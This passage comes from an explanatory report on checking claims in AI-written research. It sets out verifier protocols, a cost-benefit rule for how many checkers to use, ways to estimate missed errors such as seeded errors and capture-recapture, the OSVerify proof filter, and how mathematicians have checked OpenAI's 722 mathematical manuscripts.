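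1. The verifier opens the source, searches for other evidence and records a verdict before seeing any AI tool's opinion of the claim. They may use AI-assisted search to find papers, but should read the papers themselves and note which search tool they used.

2. The AI tool checks the same claim without being given the verifier's verdict. It must open the cited source and return the exact passages or calculations it relies on. If possible, it should come from a different developer than the system that wrote the claim, and two verifiers of the same claim should use different tools.

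3. The verifier compares the two verdicts. When they differ, the verifier checks the tool's passages in the original papers, because a quotation can be accurate and still leave out the sentence that qualifies it.

4. The verifier records a second verdict and the reason for any change, and leaves the first one in place. The record also includes the tool's verdict, its version and the date. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and in September 2026, and its false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% under the same model name.

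5. For important claims, a second person checks at least a sample of those that both the verifier and the tool passed, without being told that they passed.

Forming an unaided verdict is the part of checking that takes the most work, so some organisations will want verifiers to start from the AI tool's verdict instead. They can do this for minor claims, as long as they record that the verifier saw the tool's verdict first and nobody later counts the result as independent.

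## Setting the number of verifiers and measuring their errors

An organisation can decide how many people should check a claim by comparing the harm one more checker would prevent with what that checker would cost.

### When another verifier is worth the cost

The rule is to add a verifier as long as

chance that the claim is wrong and everyone so far has missed it × chance that the next verifier catches it × harm the error would do

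is greater than

cost of the verifier's time + chance of a new false alarm × cost of clearing it up.

Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours to check 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At the roughly $30 an hour they paid, one check costs about $13. This price is approximate because the hours include later rounds in which specialists weighed an AI agent's evidence. The table applies the rule to the running example, assuming that resolving a false alarm takes another expert as long as a check. In this example, 10% of claims are wrong, each verifier catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and the verifiers' misses have a correlation of 0.3.

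| Verifier | New errors caught per 1,000 claims | Worth adding if one error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | $230 |
| Second | 17 | $810 |
| Third | 7.5 | $1,800 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | $3,300 |

In a low-stakes case, an error in a background sentence of an internal survey might waste ten hours of a colleague's time, or $300. The first verifier costs a little under $14 and prevents an average of $18 of harm. The second would prevent only $5, so one is enough. If the error would waste only one hour, the first verifier would prevent less than $2 of harm on average and wouldn't be worth the cost.

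In a high-stakes case, a laboratory uses a number to decide whether to spend $20,000 on an experiment. The second verifier prevents about $340 of harm and the third about $150, and each still costs less than $14. Under the beta-binomial model, the rule supports adding verifiers up to the ninth. If instead nobody can catch one-sixth of the errors, which is equally consistent with a correlation of 0.3, the rule supports only four. Three or four verifiers are therefore easy to justify, and after that the money is probably better spent on a different kind of check, such as repeating the analysis from the raw data.

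Some harms, such as an injury to a patient, are hard to price. The last column is still useful, because judging whether an error would do more than $1,800 of harm is easier than naming an exact figure. The thresholds rise as errors become rarer. If only 2% of claims are wrong, a second verifier is worth adding only when an error costs more than about $4,000.

The rule requires a detection rate, and one taken from someone else's study may be badly wrong for an organisation's own verifiers. The organisation can estimate what its verifiers miss in three practical ways.

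### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure how often verifiers miss errors is to plant some in secret and count how many they catch. If they catch 20 of 30, the estimated detection rate is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 81%.

That range affects the organisation's estimate of how many genuine errors remain. If the same verifiers also caught 20 genuine errors, a detection rate of 67% would mean that the text contained about 30 and that about 10 remain. At 81%, about 5 would remain, and at 49%, about 21. Measuring the detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 340 seeded errors, so most organisations would have to pool results from many reports.

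Planted errors need to resemble the ones AI systems make. Huang and colleagues offer a guide by sorting the mistakes in their pilot by the stage of research at which they arose. Some arose in collecting sources, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper, some in analysing them, such as reversing cause and effect, and some in generalising too far, such as dropping a qualifier. Altering a genuine sentence in one of these ways is much quicker than checking claims from scratch, because the person planting the error only has to confirm that the change made the sentence false.

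The experts' time is the larger expense. About a quarter of the items in that study were hidden tests, so an organisation that copied the design would spend about that share of its checking budget on claims whose answers it already knew. It can use a smaller share if it checks reports regularly and pools the results over several months. Some of the hidden claims should be correct, or the test can't measure false alarms. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before publication.

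Seeded errors can also show whether two verifiers tend to miss the same errors, but only if there are many of them. If each verifier misses a third of 30 seeded errors, they should have about 3 misses in common if their misses are unrelated and about 5 if the correlation is 0.3. A difference of two could easily be luck. With 300 seeded errors, the expected numbers are 33 and 53.

### Comparing two verifiers' lists

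*Capture-recapture* doesn't require planted errors. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that one verifier finds 12 errors and another, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are on both lists. The second verifier found 6 of the first one's 12, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. If her 10 are half of the total, there are about 20:

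estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors, so about 4 remain. With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate substantially. If they had found 5 errors in common, the estimated total would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17.

More seriously, the method assumes the verifiers' misses are unrelated. If some errors are easy for everyone and others hard, both lists contain mostly easy ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. In the running example there are 20 errors, and each verifier finds 12. With a correlation of 0.3, they have 8.6 in common on average, which gives an estimated total of 16.7. Together they have found 15.4, so the estimate implies that about 1 error remains, when the true number is between 4 and 5. Errors that neither verifier could catch don't affect the estimate.

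The result should therefore be treated as a minimum. If it suggests that a worrying number of errors remain, the organisation should check again, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few remain. The estimate can be too high when verifiers use very different methods, because each finds errors that the other tends to miss. False alarms also inflate it, so someone should confirm the errors before counting them. If the second verifier has seen the first one's list, the overlap between their findings can't be used to estimate how many errors remain.

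### Re-checking claims that passed

The third way is to recheck a random sample of the claims that passed. If none of 100 is wrong, the error rate among all passed claims could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup>). When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes 300 claims, or about 125 hours at 25 minutes each.

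The 3% limit holds only if the second check catches every error. If the re-checker misses 40% of errors, the limit rises to about 5%. But an earlier verifier has already missed these errors, so a typical re-checker would miss more of them, 58% at a correlation of 0.3. The limit is then about 7%, so 1,000 passed claims could still contain 70 errors. It is therefore better to check a small sample very thoroughly, by a different method and with no time limit, than to check a large sample the same way as before.

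Random checks may also make authors more careful. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way*, simulated 100 laboratories competing to publish. Without audits, the laboratories cut corners to publish more, and the false positive rate rose to its maximum in nearly every run. Auditing about 2% of papers prevented this in 95% of runs, at an estimated cost of $169 per published paper. Random errors of up to about 20% in the auditors' counts made little difference. The researchers assumed that audited laboratories and their close associates would put in more effort, and most of the benefit came from this assumption. Someone who publishes AI-written reports might respond the same way, although nobody seems to have tested it.

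### Correcting a published accuracy figure

Verifiers' mistakes also distort the error rates that studies publish. If a share *p* of statements is wrong, verifiers with detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f* will flag

share flagged = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Solving for *p* gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

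*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Evaluators judged 79.4% of the AI system Kosmos's statements accurate and flagged the other 20.6%. If they caught 60% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct statements, the true error rate was (0.206 − 0.05) / (0.6 − 0.05), or about 28%, and about 72% of the statements were accurate.

Those values of *d* and *f* are assumptions, because nobody planted errors in the Kosmos evaluation, and the answer depends heavily on them. An evaluator who reanalyses the data without seeing the code could easily reject more correct statements. With a false alarm rate of 15%, the same formula gives an error rate of only 12%, so the published figure would make Kosmos look less accurate than it is. The correction also magnifies chance variation. With only 102 statements, the flagged share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 29%, which the first pair of assumptions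 turns into a true error rate of 16% to 44%. A dozen or so planted errors would have given readers some basis for choosing *d*, though they wouldn't have removed the uncertainty.

### Sharing out scarce experts

Few organisations can afford to have two experts check every claim. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical for deep research reports even with enough money, because so few people know each narrow subject well. Organisations therefore have to choose which claims get the most attention.

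Suppose that 40 of the 200 claims in the running example are consequential and contain 4 of the 20 errors. The table compares several arrangements, allowing 25 minutes per check. Its figures for the AI tool come from DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, which caught about three-quarters of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 12% of supported ones. The table also assumes that a person reviewing the tool's flags recognises 80% of the real errors among them, close to the share of disputes that the specialists settled correctly.

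| Arrangement | Expert hours | Errors left | Errors left in consequential claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person on every claim | 83 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Two people on every claim | 167 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Two on consequential claims, one on the rest | 100 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Two on consequential claims, none on the rest | 33 | 16.9 | 0.9 |
| AI tool on every claim, one person on those it flags | 15 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
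| Two on consequential claims, AI tool and then one person on the rest | 45 | 7.3 | 0.9 |

Assigning a second person only to consequential claims protects those claims just as well as double-checking every claim does, and saves 67 hours. The last arrangement does equally well in less than half the time the third takes. DeepFact-Eval adds little to the total cost, at about $1.16 per claim, or $0.21 with some loss of accuracy if it checks claims in groups of ten.

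However, the last two rows depend on the tool performing as well on new material as it did in Huang and colleagues' test, which may have favoured it. If it performs worse, more errors will remain, and nobody will notice because no person checks the claims it passes. An organisation that relies on this arrangement should regularly have people check a random sample of those claims.

Another option is to divide the work by kind of error, so that one person looks up references and traces numbers while another judges whether the conclusions follow. If each looks only for their assigned kind, only one person can catch each error instead of two. To match two general verifiers, who together miss 23% of errors in the example, each specialist must miss no more than 23% of the errors assigned to them. That is realistic for looking up references but doubtful for judging inferences.

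Machine filtering is most useful when nearly everything is wrong, as when an AI system makes many attempts at a hard problem. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVerify, a filter for mathematical proofs. One AI component searches the whole proof and smaller pieces of it for possible errors. Another judges each suspected error 16 times, classifying it as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The filter discards a proof if any one suspected error is rated serious in enough of its 16 judgments, and people review the remaining proofs.

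The researchers set the filter to discard at most 5% of valid proofs, because discarding a rare correct one could lose a discovery. On 94 attempted solutions to research-level problems, simple voting by the same AI model removed 36% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify removed 58%. If one attempt in ten is valid, experts would read ten proofs for each valid one without a filter, about seven with voting, and about five with OSVerify. Across all the tests, OSVerify let 46% fewer invalid proofs reach reviewers than voting did, or 57% fewer after further training. The researchers chose these cut-offs using the same proofs they tested on, which inflates the results. When they set the cut-off on separate competition problems, the filter still removed 45 of 58 invalid proofs and discarded 2 of 50 valid ones.

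With OSVerify, people read what the machine passes, so they can still catch errors it missed, and the main risk is losing good work that it rejects. When people instead read what the machine flags, as with the AI tool in the table, any errors it misses reach the reader unchecked.

### What existing rules require

Established rules mostly ask for one or two people. The standards that accompany Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews call for two people to extract outcome data, which feed directly into the conclusions. As Mathes and colleagues quoted them in 2017, the standards do not require two people for descriptions of the studies. The US Institute of Medicine asked for at least two researchers to work independently on numbers and other critical data. Both rules focus effort on the items that matter most, as in the third row of the table.

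The number of checkers varies more in newsrooms. Magazines with a checking department usually assign each article to one checker, who goes back to the writer's sources and often phones the people quoted. At PolitiFact, a reporter researches a politician's statement and proposes a rating, and three editors then vote on it. The editors all start from the same reporter's article, so they are unlikely to notice evidence that the reporter didn't find, and three votes are not necessarily safer than Cochrane's two extractors. The vote is better suited to deciding between "half true" and "mostly false" than to catching errors the reporter missed.

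None of these rules bases its number of verifiers on a measured miss rate. Mathes and colleagues found the evidence behind extraction standards weak, and the larger trial of double extraction found almost no benefit from having the second person work separately. Still, if the running example's figures are roughly right, two verifiers is a sensible default for any claim where an error would cost more than about $800.

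### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Mathematicians had to decide how to check far more work than they had time for. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

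If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. This settles whether hundreds of pages of reasoning contain a mistake, which is the question human readers answer least reliably. No realistic number of extra verifiers could give the same assurance. But people still have to answer several other questions.

One question for verifiers is whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. A slightly wrong definition can turn a famous problem into an easier one, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the easier problem. For an earlier release, people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the results, and the same model then translated the arguments into Lean, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An error in the model's interpretation of a problem could therefore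 carry over into the formal statement. A mathematician who wants an independent check should write down what the statement ought to say before reading the model's version.

Another question is whether the paper describes the proof that the computer checked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be right, but the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

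Lean also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But GPT-5 had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's earlier set of ten used recent ideas without properly citing them. Checking for prior work takes a literature search by someone who knows the field.

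For the results without a Lean proof, people have to check the reasoning too. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae reports that outside experts found it. Who found it matters because an author who catches its own errors within a day has a better checking process than one that relies on readers to find them.

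Outside checking since then has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some manuscripts are hard to check. A mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

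Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found substantive mathematical mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision. It is unclear whether any of the 11 belong to the October release. But if they are typical of OpenAI's papers, most of the unformalised manuscripts probably contain a flaw, even where the theorem is true.

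OpenAI changed its approach for its next results, which it announced on 26 October. It asked outside experts to examine and explain a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard some computing problems are. The group includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. They have no obvious reason to want the disproof to be right, although OpenAI chose them and they will get credit for the papers they write about it. Five physicists are examining a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and won't release it until they are convinced it is correct. In both cases, experts have time to study one result instead of choosing among hundreds.

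A full check of the 722 October manuscripts would take years. Barnett and colleagues budgeted one auditor-month for every ten papers, and their audits did not involve working through proofs. Even at that rate, one auditor would need about six years. The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the total, are weak evidence of how many serious errors remain, because mathematicians have mostly read the manuscripts that interested them.

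A random sample would be much more informative. If specialists thoroughly checked 60 randomly chosen main results without a Lean proof and found no fatal errors, the share of such results with a fatal error would probably be below 5%. They should sample from the 372 families rather than from individual manuscripts, since one mistake can invalidate several related papers. For results with a Lean proof, two people could separately compare the formal statement with the published claim, which would take much less time than following the whole argument.
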